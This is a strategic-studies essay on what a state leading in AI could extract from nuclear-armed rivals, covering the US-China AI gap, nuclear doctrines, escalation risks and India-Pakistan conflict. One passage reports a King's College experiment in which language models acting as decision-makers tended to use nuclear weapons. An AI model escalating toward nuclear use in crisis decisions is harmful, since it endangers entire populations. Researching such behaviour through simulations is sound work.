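# What an AI leader could force on nuclear-armed rivals without threatening their vital interests

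## What nuclear weapons rule out, and what an AI leader might still demand

Of the nine states with nuclear weapons, the United States and China also build the world's strongest artificial intelligence systems, and either might one day pull clearly ahead. The other would then be weaker in most respects but still able to destroy the leader's cities. Researchers disagree about how much the leader could make such a rival concede short of war. The leader would use trade terms, technical standards, sanctions, cyber operations and small moves in disputed territory, without threatening anything the rival would use nuclear weapons to protect.

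An *AI leader* here means a state that is clearly ahead of its rivals in AI systems and in the computing power to run them. Much of the American writing on the subject hopes for an American leader or fears a Chinese one. The same reasoning applies whichever country leads, and it helps to test each demand by swapping the names.

### The vocabulary of pressure

*Coercion* means getting another state to act, or to hold back, by threatening or inflicting harm. China used it when it put export controls on critical minerals during a trade dispute with the United States. Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen mention the episode in *AI and Grand Strategy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, and note that China later rolled back the controls.

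Strategists split coercion into two kinds. *Deterrence* persuades a state not to do something, as when a nuclear-armed country warns that it would answer an invasion with nuclear weapons. *Compellence* makes a state do something, or stop doing it. In 1962, for example, the United States blockaded Cuba to back its demand that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from the island. Compellence is usually harder because the target has to change course publicly, whereas a state that heeds a deterrent threat carries on as before, and nobody can prove that it ever meant to do otherwise. Most of what an AI leader might want from a rival falls under compellence.

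*Denial* limits what a rival can do, whether or not it agrees to anything. For example, to the extent that American curbs on the sale of high-end chips to China work, they do so by keeping chips out of Chinese data centres. Denial can therefore weaken a rival without winning any concessions from it, which makes it easy to overrate as a form of influence.

*Second-strike capability* is the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described Britain's version in a March 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines. Each submarine carries a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The letter may contain an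 order to fire back.

*Vital interests* are what a state would risk nuclear war to protect, usually its survival, its regime and its core territory. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib think that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear retaliation for an invasion of its own territory, but probably not for Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

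A *red line* is the point, declared or not, past which a state would respond with force or nuclear weapons. China declared one in a 2005 law that provides for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes. Red lines don't always match vital interests. A government can bluff by declaring a red line over something it wouldn't fight for, or leave the line vague so that others keep their distance.

### How large the lead is in late 2026

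By most measures, the United States leads in AI models by months rather than years. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days each major open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) trailed the first publicly available proprietary model to reach the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. The best proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, had 368. An earlier Anthropic model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before.

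The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until the next strong Chinese release. The method also leaves out closed Chinese models and unreleased American ones, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier in private. The race looked even closer for a short while in October. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reported that Moonshot's model had scored 55 on a different index, three points behind the best American model of the day and two ahead of the flagship models of three American companies.

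Other estimates of China's lag are larger. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, examined the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and an American crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

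The gap has also been wider in hacking than in general ability, which matters because cyberattack is one of the main ways an AI leader might put pressure on a nuclear power. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint British and American test in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 attacked a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so 20 times on average. These results date from July, and Moonshot has since replaced the model, so the present gap may well be smaller.

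A lead of three to eight months is probably shorter than the leads that theorists of AI dominance mostly have in mind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in 1991. He added that a lead of only months might be enough if AI progress became very fast. No state has yet had a lead of even a year, let alone tried to coerce a nuclear power with one. The available evidence comes from older advantages: bigger economies, control of supply chains, and access to a rival's computer networks.

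### If the second strike survives

What can an AI leader obtain if the follower can still answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one? All the cases that follow assume that it can. Some writers reject this assumption, and if they are right the question is mostly moot, because a leader that could disarm its rival could demand whatever it liked.

*Situational Awareness* contains the boldest version of that view. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to find even the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones to sabotage nuclear forces from within, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) makes the related argument that a large AI lead could upset the balance in which each side refrains from a major attack because the other's weapons would survive it.

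Winter-Levy and Lalwani think escaping nuclear retaliation is much harder than it sounds. They told 80,000 Hours that an attacker could try to destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the links its leaders would use to order a reply, or shoot down whatever the rival launches. Destroying the weapons requires finding all of them. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one is enough to effectively lose the war. Missile trucks can hide under netting and move among decoys, neither of which requires good AI. Cutting the links is difficult because some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit may not reach them. Shooting down missiles is difficult because decoys often cost far less than interceptors. Winter-Levy mentioned an American missile defence plan that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's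 long-range missiles, but not Russia's.

Nobody can rehearse any of the three routes, so a president would have to stake American or Chinese cities on a system that had never run against the real target. This seems to be an old difficulty in military history, and AI doesn't obviously remove it.

<!-- Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "Military planners have long faced this difficulty, and AI doesn't obviously remove it." -->

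Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that if AI advances faster than rivals can adapt, dangerous windows may open. Some would be hard to see, because a state that got much better at analysing the intelligence it already collects would have no new hardware for others to notice. An arsenal's survival is also a matter of degree. Many academics hold that destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal gains nothing useful, because the remaining tenth would still be ruinous. American policy has long leaned towards "damage limitation", the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that a state able to limit its losses can make more believable threats. On that view, an AI leader could gain leverage by shrinking a rival's second strike without removing it. The supposition therefore has to be fairly strong, namely that the follower keeps enough weapons to do damage the leader finds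 unacceptable, and that both of them know it.

### A ladder of demands

The table puts seven possible demands in rising order of what the target would lose by agreeing.

| Demand | What it might look like | Main stake for the target | Below the nuclear threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of access to AI models and chips | The leader sells only to buyers who accept its inspections | Cost, delay, some privacy | Yes, unless the terms amount to a cut-off |
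| Adoption of the leader's standards | The rival's firms build to the leader's technical rules | Licence fees, influence over later rules | Yes |
| Market opening | The leader's AI companies may serve the rival's banks and hospitals | Domestic industry, control of data | Yes, in most cases |
| An end to arms supplies to a third country | The rival stops arming a state at war with the leader's partner | An ally, a reputation for loyalty | Disputed |
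| Limits on the rival's own AI programme | A cap on computing power, with foreign inspectors | Future economic and military power | Heavily disputed |
| Limits on its nuclear forces | Fewer missiles, no new submarines | The deterrent itself | Disputed; depends on whether the limits are mutual |
| Territory or regime | A province changes hands, or the leadership steps down | The state as it exists | No |

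The order is only a rough guide. A ruling party that depends on controlling information might mind having a foreign AI company in its schools more than losing a distant client state.

A demand to stop supplying arms to a client is hard to place because the stakes vary so much from war to war. Goldstein and Salib describe a convention that nuclear powers neither use nor threaten to use nuclear weapons in proxy wars, which would put this demand safely below the threshold. Russia's nuclear threats over Western arms for Ukraine fit badly with the second part of that convention. A supplier may also care enough about its client to refuse whatever the leader offers or threatens, even if nuclear weapons play no part.

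Washington and Moscow signed several treaties that capped both their nuclear arsenals. A cap on only one side would be harder to get, because the target would have to give up part of what protects it from all the other demands. An AI lead could add to the difficulty. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect states that feel less sure of their second strike to build more warheads and decoys.

The largest dispute is over whether a follower's own AI programme is a vital interest. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make the best case that it is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state which built and controlled a highly capable AI would threaten its peers' survival so directly that they might sabotage the project. If they are right, a follower has strong reason to see its own programme as insurance, and a demand to cap it as a demand to accept permanent weakness. That weakness might in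 time extend to its nuclear arsenal, leaving it unable to protect any of its vital interests.

Lonergan and Jensen, writing for CSIS, see much less at stake. They argue from "restraint", a school of American strategy that favors fewer military commitments abroad. By its standards, a gap in AI matters only if it grows large enough to endanger the homeland. They do not consider China's pursuit of AI dominance an existential threat to the United States. A Chinese strategist could presumably say the same about an American lead. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) goes further and treats the argument of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as a prime example of hype. Winter-Levy adds that leaders know what nuclear war looks like, but have little idea what it would be like to live in a world where another state had won the AI race.

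At present, a threat to start a nuclear war over a cap on data centres would be hard to believe, for roughly the reason Winter-Levy gives. It would become more credible if AI began to endanger submarines and missile trucks, so this demand could move up the ladder as the technology improves. It also overlaps with the lowest demand. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend on how many advanced chips a country has. A leader that tightens its terms of sale far enough caps the rival's AI programme by denying it chips, and the rival has to decide when an irritating trade rule has become a threat to its future.

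### Two opposed predictions

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage that AI might bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state "project power widely and subdue adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence". A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the winner's will. They suggest that subnuclear dominance might come from an AI-enabled cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), or next-generation drones.

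The higher level resembles what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. Winter-Levy finds that concept underspecified because it doesn't distinguish between having a capability, being willing to use it and getting the political result one wanted. A technological lead directly supplies only the capability. The United States had nuclear weapons before anyone else and did not use them to dominate the Soviet Union. It also had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars.

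Subnuclear dominance has the same problem. It leaves the target's nuclear weapons in working order, so the target could still use them in response. A cyberattack that wrecked a country's power, water and banking might cross a red line even if it left every missile intact. The more powerful the weapon, the less safely its user can assume that the contest will stay below the nuclear level. Milder uses, such as a brief blackout or the threat of one, avoid this problem but put less pressure on the target.

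Winter-Levy and Lalwani make the opposite prediction, in the interview and in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?". They argue that coercion has a limit as long as a rival can still launch a second strike. A leader that threatens a nuclear-armed state's territory, regime or other core interests risks nuclear escalation, and the outcome then depends more on which side cares enough to run that risk than on which is stronger. They point out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited influence over Moscow on matters Moscow cares about; North Korea, far poorer still, is harder to influence than its size would suggest. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the record of sanctions, information operations and cyber operations against nuclear-armed states is "extremely mixed, to put it very generally".

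The upper-bound argument is persuasive about the largest demands but less informative about smaller ones. Its examples concern issues on which the target cared a great deal, and even if nuclear weapons limit coercion, an AI leader could still make large gains within that limit. The poor record of sanctions and cyber operations is also weak evidence, because states without nuclear weapons often defy pressure too, as Vietnam and the Taliban did. A nuclear power's refusal may therefore have little to do with its arsenal. Winter-Levy himself allows that new technologies might provide a way around nuclear weapons.

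Goldstein and Salib take a middle position. If deterrence holds, they expect the AI leader to win proxy wars and start more of them, while the loser keeps its home territory but gives up "the power to police the globe". Losing that power would hurt the United States enormously, but most people wouldn't call it a vital interest. The two camps agree more than their language suggests, since both accept that a working second strike protects the core of the state. They disagree about how much lies outside that core, and whether a leader that kept winning there would end up with something close to domination.

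The two views imply different outcomes in disputes between nuclear-armed states. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, concessions should grow with the gap in power. A much stronger state should be able to get its way on arms supplies, and perhaps on its rival's technology programme, provided it leaves the rival's nuclear arsenal alone. Concessions should instead depend mainly on how much the target has at stake if Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right. The target should then concede little on the issues it cares about most, even to a much stronger state, and a wider gap should make little difference.

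Past cases can test the second prediction better than the first, because nobody has yet used the weapons that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. They could explain any failed sanction by saying that the tool was too weak. The most informative cases are therefore those in which the target refused despite severe pressure, since a stronger tool of the same kind might not have helped. If the pressure was mild, a refusal is little evidence of what an AI leader could do. A concession is much stronger evidence if the target gave up something it had said it would never give up, and did not get something of equal value in return.

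## What nuclear-armed states say they would use the weapons to protect

An AI leader that wants to avoid provoking a nuclear strike needs to know roughly what would lead each rival to launch one. Most nuclear-armed states have said something publicly about this. Russia lists conditions, China and India promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and France and Britain are deliberately vague. None of them mentions export controls, technical standards or terms of trade. Pakistan comes closest: the general who ran its nuclear planning once named economic strangulation as a reason to use nuclear weapons.

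### Russia's conditions, 2020 and 2024

Vladimir Putin approved a public statement of nuclear policy in June 2020 and replaced it in November 2024, during the war in Ukraine. CNA's *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020) is an American translation of the first, and the Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) is the official English version of the second.

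| Condition for possible nuclear use | June 2020 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile launch | Reliable information that missiles are attacking Russia or its allies | Unchanged |
| Nuclear, chemical or biological attack | On the territory of Russia or its allies | Also on Russian forces and facilities abroad |
| Interference with nuclear forces | Actions against critical state or military sites that would disrupt a nuclear response | Unchanged in substance |
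| Conventional attack | On Russia, when "the very existence of the state is in jeopardy" | On Russia or Belarus, when it creates "a critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity |
| Massed air attack | Not listed | Reliable data that many aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons have taken off and crossed the border |

The change to the condition on conventional attacks matters most, because losing a province might not end the Russian state, but Moscow could easily call it a critical threat to territorial integrity. The stricter "very existence" test lasted from 2010 to 2024 (Kacprzyk, *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, 2024). The new condition on massed air attacks is also loose, since it sets no minimum size and doesn't require the incoming weapons to be nuclear.

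Russia also made smaller changes in the same direction. In 2020 it described nuclear weapons as "exclusively" a means of deterrence and promised to keep its forces at a "minimally sufficient" level. The 2024 text drops both qualifiers and a commitment to observe arms control obligations. Russia also now treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both.

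Apart from these conditions, Russia lists the dangers that its nuclear forces are meant to neutralise. The list has grown from six items to ten and now includes the expansion of alliances towards Russia's borders, large military exercises nearby, and attempts to isolate part of Russian territory by blocking transport links. A blockade of Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave between Poland and Lithuania, would fit that last description. Moscow describes these dangers as risks that might become threats, but has not declared that it would use nuclear weapons over any of them.

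The condition on interference is the most relevant to cyber operations, but its translations differ. The ministry's English translation uses "actions by an adversary affecting" critical infrastructure. The Russia Maritime Studies Institute's *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), a translation from the US Naval War College, uses "a strike by an adversary", which suggests missiles or bombs. The Russian noun, *vozdeistvie*, usually means an effect or influence, so the ministry's broader wording is probably closer. Under that wording, malicious code that cut the links to Russia's missile forces would meet the condition, as a bomb would.

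### The promises not to go first

China has a much simpler position. In a July 2019 defence white paper, it committed itself to no first use of nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". It repeated the pledge in November 2025 and called its policy the most stable and predictable of any nuclear-weapon state's. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026) collects these statements with the official texts of the other four states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers.

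Taken literally, China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first would let an AI leader bankrupt Chinese firms, black out Chinese cities and even defeat the Chinese navy without facing a nuclear reply. Relying on that would be reckless. Beijing also has "core interests", which its 2011 white paper, *China's Peaceful Development*, lists as state sovereignty, national security, territorial integrity, national reunification, the political system and social stability, and the basic safeguards for sustainable economic and social development. The last item is broad enough to cover a severe embargo on advanced chips.

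Beijing has not said that it would use nuclear weapons to defend these interests, so the list is better read as showing where China would resist hard by other means. Those could include conventional war, which is an explicit option under the 2005 law on Taiwan. China would be under the most pressure to break its no-first-use pledge if it were losing such a war, or if conventional weapons were destroying its nuclear missiles. It has never had to decide whether to keep the pledge in either situation.

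India made a similar pledge in a January 2003 cabinet statement. It said it would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or on its forces anywhere, with an exception for a major biological or chemical attack. In 2019 the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said that India had kept to no first use but that what happened in future would depend on circumstances. The 2003 statement still stands, but his remark suggests that a government could easily withdraw it.

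### France and Britain: vague on purpose

French governments say that their nuclear weapons protect France's vital interests, but they decline to define those interests. In the July 2025 review reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, France promises to deter any form of state aggression against them, "whether nuclear or otherwise". The president alone decides what the vital interests are. France says the ambiguity is meant to stop an aggressor from finding a way around deterrence.

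In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron added to the ambiguity. He said that France's interests included its mainland and overseas territory but extended beyond its borders. He refused to give European allies a firm guarantee, saying that a rigid one would lower the nuclear threshold and give adversaries more certainty. He also announced that France would increase its number of warheads, stop publishing figures on its arsenal, and adopt a policy of "forward deterrence" under which French nuclear aircraft could deploy temporarily to allied countries.

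Britain says it would turn to nuclear weapons only to defend itself or its NATO allies, and only in an extreme case. The government's 2025 defence review describes the country as "deliberately ambiguous about precisely when, how, and at what scale" it would use them. Britain promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that keep to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but reserves the right to review that promise if emerging technologies come to have an impact comparable to chemical or biological weapons. The promise never covered China or Russia, which have nuclear weapons, but the reservation suggests that British officials can imagine a non-nuclear technology serious enough to justify a nuclear response.

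### The American wording on non-nuclear attacks

American governments have kept the phrase "extreme circumstances" while changing what it covers. In 2018 the first Trump administration added that they could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump strategy review calls for building smaller nuclear weapons* (2018), such attacks included those on the population or infrastructure of the United States, its allies and its partners, and on American or allied nuclear forces and their command and warning systems.

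The Pentagon presented this as a clarification of long-standing policy. Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on the National Security Council under Barack Obama, said that it made first use possible in more scenarios. Wolfsthal seems to have the stronger case, because attacks on infrastructure are a much larger category than attacks on nuclear forces. Much of the dispute was about hacking. *Yes, a cyberattack could spur the president to launch a nuclear attack* (Defense News, 2018) quotes a leaked draft that mentions attacks on American nuclear command systems in space and cyberspace.

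Joe Biden's administration considered and rejected a no-first-use policy in 2022, keeping a role for nuclear weapons in deterring what it called "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks" (quoted in TheBlaze's *Pentagon changes postwar policy to allow nuclear strikes against non-nuclear threats*). The second Trump administration has decided against a formal nuclear posture review. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that the first Trump term's declaratory policy was "very good", according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*.

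The choice of weapons may change. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang 2026) reports that a Pentagon review will recommend more limited nuclear options, which probably means additional short-range, lower-yield weapons. Colby argued in August that the existing strategic options could cause a catastrophe far larger than the dispute at hand or, more plausibly, lead a president to refuse to use them. He also said that because both the United States and China have nuclear weapons, neither can "absolutely dominate". Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe a similar upper limit on coercion.

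Smaller nuclear weapons would make an American nuclear threat more believable in a smaller dispute. Some American analysts want them for use against a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and a 2022 report that Colby co-wrote recommended planning limited nuclear strikes on both China's troops and its defence industry. Adm. Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, says the weapons are meant to make adversaries less willing to use similar ones. Either way, a China that led in AI and pressed its advantage in the western Pacific might face a nuclear threat earlier than the wording of American policy implies.

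### Pakistan's four thresholds

Pakistan has no published doctrine of the Russian kind. The best-known account comes from Gen. Khalid Kidwai, then head of the army division that manages its nuclear weapons, who spoke to two visiting Italian physicists. As Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini (2002), in *Nuclear safety, nuclear stability and nuclear strategy in Pakistan*, report the conversation, Kidwai said that the weapons were aimed only at India and that Pakistan would use them only if its existence as a state were at stake. He then gave four ways that might happen:

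- India conquers a large part of Pakistan's territory.
- India destroys a large part of its land or air forces.
- India proceeds to "the economic strangling of Pakistan".
- India pushes Pakistan into political destabilisation or creates large-scale internal subversion.

The physicists warn that their quotations convey the precise meaning but not always the exact words. The Coalition to Oppose the Arms Trade's *Economic Threat May Push Pakistan to Use Nuclear Weapons* reproduces a news story about their report. The story adds the loss of shared river water to the economic threshold. Nobody gave a figure for how much lost trade or water would cross that threshold.

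Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini asked Kidwai whether the conditions were too broad and vague. He answered that rational decision-making would keep both countries well away from them. The visitors were not reassured, and compared the arrangement to a local doomsday machine. Their doubt is reasonable, because rational Indian leaders can only avoid a threshold they can locate, and an economy can weaken for years without a clear point at which strangulation began.

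Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons, so it publishes no conditions for using them. North Korea passed a law in 2022 that allows it to use nuclear weapons in response to a nuclear or non-nuclear attack on its leadership or nuclear command, or if it judges that such an attack is imminent.

### Which kinds of pressure count as triggers

In the table below, "open" means that the government has neither listed the act nor excluded it.

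| State | Loss of territory | Threat to regime | Attack on nuclear forces or command | Conventional defeat | Cyber attack | Economic blockade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2020 | Only if the state's existence is at stake | Only if the state's existence is at stake | Listed | Only if the state's existence is at stake | Implied, if it disrupts a nuclear response | Not listed |
| Russia, 2024 | Listed, if the threat is "critical" | Implied by "sovereignty" | Listed | Only if the threat is "critical" | Implied, if it disrupts a nuclear response | Isolating territory is a listed danger, not a trigger |
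| China | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded, unless the attack is nuclear | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| France | Open; territory is a vital interest | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Britain | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| United States | Open | Open | Listed | Open | Implied, if the effects are strategic | Open |
| India | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded, unless the attack is nuclear, chemical or biological | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
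| Pakistan (Kidwai, 2002) | Listed, if India takes a large part | Listed | Not listed separately | Listed | Not listed; might count as subversion | Listed |

Most of the pressure an AI leader would apply falls outside every listed trigger. Only Pakistan lists sanctions, and it means Indian sanctions severe enough to strangle its economy. Small territorial moves would not meet Pakistan's threshold of losing a "large part" of its territory. They probably would not meet Russia's threshold of a "critical threat" either, although Moscow would decide what was critical.

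Cyber operations are the main exception. Russia and the United States both specify the harm they would respond to, but not the means of causing it. An intrusion that disables nuclear command meets both countries' conditions, while one that steals documents falls far short of either. An attack that shut down the American power grid could meet the American condition, but Russia's covers civilian infrastructure only if the damage affects its nuclear response.

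### Why the texts leave so much uncertain

Governments write these public documents partly to influence their readers. Johnson points out in *Russia's Deceptive Nuclear Policy* that Russia, like any nuclear power, must have secret guidance for using the weapons and would hardly publish it. Even the published statements can be read in opposite ways. Russia says that it aims to stop a conflict from escalating and to end it on acceptable terms. PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, notes that Russian and Western readers interpret this differently. Many in the West see a plan to fire a few nuclear weapons early to frighten the other side into stopping, a strategy they call "escalate to de-escalate".

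Vagueness appeals to governments because even a small risk of nuclear retaliation can deter a rival. Suppose a rival would gain *G* from a provocation, lose *L* if it led to nuclear retaliation, and estimates the probability of retaliation as *p*. It should hold back when *p* × *L* is greater than *G*. If *L* is ten thousand times *G*, any risk above one in ten thousand is enough. A clear and credible line reduces *p* almost to zero for everything short of it, so rivals know which provocations are safe, while a vague line spreads a small risk over many more acts.

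*p* is only what the rival believes, and a government that is bluffing can publish the same sentence just as easily as one that would really fire. A rival that has ignored several vague warnings without suffering for it will lower its estimate, perhaps just before it reaches a line the government would fire to defend. Retaliation over a minor provocation would also be disastrous for the retaliator, so for small enough acts *p* may be too low to matter.

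France's ambiguity about its vital interests makes an adversary more likely to misjudge them, and French planners allow for this. If an adversary attacks after such a mistake, the president may order a single nuclear warning strike, which France would not repeat, to show that the nature of the conflict has changed.

Actions such as raising alert levels are more informative than doctrine, but states don't always take them. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, the former Indian diplomat Sood observes that nuclear manipulation between India and Pakistan often relies on "rhetorical noise" rather than raised alert levels. Pakistan's rhetoric has been confusing even on basic points. When asked about no first use in 2008, President Asif Ali Zardari said he was against nuclear warfare altogether. People took this as an endorsement of a no-first-use policy, and the military pushed back,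 according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*.

States also change their conditions for using nuclear weapons, and recent changes have mostly widened them to cover more acts. The United States widened its conditions in 2018, and Russia did so in 2024. In 1999 Pakistani officials spoke of a major military defeat or the loss of vital cities, economic centres or communications; in 2002 Kidwai's version added economic strangulation and subversion.

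Conventional military weakness may be one reason states widen the conditions for nuclear use. Kacprzyk, writing for the Polish research institute PISM, saw Russia's 2024 revision as both an attempt to intimidate NATO and a reflection of Russia's weakened conventional forces. He did not think it made nuclear use in the current war more likely. A retired Pakistani army chief told Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini that India's army was three times the size of Pakistan's, its air force five times and its navy six. A state that falls behind in conventional power has good reason to rely more on nuclear weapons. If states that are behind in AI respond the same way, each gain the leader makes could narrow what it can safely do next. But two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and the United States widened its policy in 2018 without any comparable weakness.

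### When one satellite serves two kinds of war

Even an AI leader that knew each rival's actual threshold for nuclear use could cross one by accident. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), the physicist James Acton examined systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. His main example is American early-warning satellites, which detect the heat of a missile launch. They alert the United States to a nuclear attack and also help its regional defences shoot down conventional missiles.

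Suppose that China is fighting a conventional war over Taiwan and disables American early-warning satellites to help its missiles get through. Washington would lose part of its ability to see a nuclear attack coming and might conclude that China was preparing one, which Acton calls misinterpreted warning. Even if American leaders read China's motive correctly, they might fear that they were losing their chance to limit the damage from a later nuclear strike, and act while they still could. They might also fear that their own nuclear forces were becoming vulnerable to a first strike.

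An American attack could create the same problem for China. China's 2019 white paper describes its Rocket Force as containing both nuclear and conventional missile units. If the two kinds of unit share communications, an attack meant to disable the conventional missiles could also cut off the nuclear ones.

Cyber operations make this worse because the code that gathers information from a network may also provide the access needed to disable it. A defender who finds an intruder in a shared military network can't easily tell which the intruder intended, and may have little time to find out. Intrusions into civilian networks, such as those for power and water, create the same doubt to a lesser degree.

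In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) expects that states less sure of their second-strike capability will be more likely to build AI into their nuclear systems in dangerous ways, including ways that speed up escalation. An AI leader that kept breaking into a rival's command networks could encourage the rival to do this, even if it never intended to interfere with the weapons.

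So far the danger is largely theoretical, and people have handled false alarms cautiously before. Horowitz recalls that in 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction and reported it as one. But Petrov was working in peacetime, and a commander who had just lost satellites to a real enemy would have more reason to believe such a warning.

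### What simulated crises suggest

Some researchers have tried to find the threshold for nuclear use by simulating crises with language models as the decision-makers. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay by Leo Keay for the British defence institute RUSI, mentions an experiment at King's College London in which models tended to use nuclear weapons against each other. Keay considers those scenarios too abstract to reveal much about real escalation.

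In his own simulations, he studied American nuclear strategy in scenarios that included a war with China over Taiwan in 2030 and a war involving both China and Russia in 2035. He gave doctrine texts, historical cases and lessons from war games to a model and required it to weigh escalation against restraint at each decision. He repeated the process hundreds of times.

First use of nuclear weapons tended to come when one side faced imminent conventional defeat in the region, well before state collapse. It was usually limited and aimed at military targets. Decisive victories were rare, and most runs ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining amid severe damage.

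If real leaders behaved this way, the threshold for nuclear use would be lower than the phrase "the very existence of the state" suggests. An AI leader that used AI-guided drones to rout a rival's army in a regional war could face nuclear use while the rival's capital was still safe. An American official quoted in Breaking Defense (2026) is more worried about a regional war in which someone uses nuclear weapons locally than about a mass attack on the United States. Sanctions and export controls are much less likely to lead to nuclear use, unless they start a war.

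The simulations are weak evidence about real leaders, though. Keay describes their purpose as exploration, not prediction. He reports reaching similar conclusions from human tabletop exercises, but he also used insights from such exercises to design the simulations, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A language model learns from what people have written about nuclear war, and strategists have written a great deal about limited use in losing regional wars. Unlike a real leader, the model has no cities to lose or officers who might refuse an order. There is also almost nothing to check the results against, because no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and none has ever used one against a state that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

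## India and Pakistan: limited war between nuclear-armed states

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and have fought each other several times since. India is much stronger. *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (Kapur 2005) put its economy at more than seven times the size of Pakistan's. India's main demand is that Pakistan stop supporting militants who attack Indian targets, mostly in Kashmir, which both countries claim. This demand falls well short of Pakistan's declared nuclear thresholds. Their conflicts are therefore good evidence of what a stronger nuclear power can get by using limited force against a weaker one.

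### Why nuclear weapons may encourage small wars

The *stability–instability paradox* is the claim that mutual nuclear deterrence makes smaller wars and provocations safer to start. Glenn Snyder set it out in 1965, and Robert Jervis returned to it in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984). If two states both have a second-strike capability, neither can win an all-out nuclear war, so neither will start one on purpose. Each knows this, which makes it hard to believe a threat of nuclear war over a border raid or a limited invasion. A state that expects to win with conventional weapons therefore has less reason to hold back in a small dispute.

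The original worry was about Europe, where American planners in the 1950s thought the Soviet Union had the stronger army and might seize territory because Washington would not sacrifice its own cities to save French or German ones. According to Kapur, the United States responded by deliberately making escalation more likely. It stationed troops in Europe as a tripwire and put short-range nuclear weapons where an invading army would either overrun them or provoke their use.

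Kapur argues that the paradox doesn't fit South Asia. In Europe, the state that seemed to want more territory was also the stronger one, whereas Pakistan, which wants to change the border in Kashmir, has the weaker army. Kapur estimated that Pakistan could hold its own for the first few weeks of a war, but that after about six weeks India would have some 28 divisions in the field against Pakistan's 21, and would win over several months. If both governments were certain that a conventional war would stay conventional, Pakistan would be foolish to make any incursion, because India could respond with a full-scale invasion.

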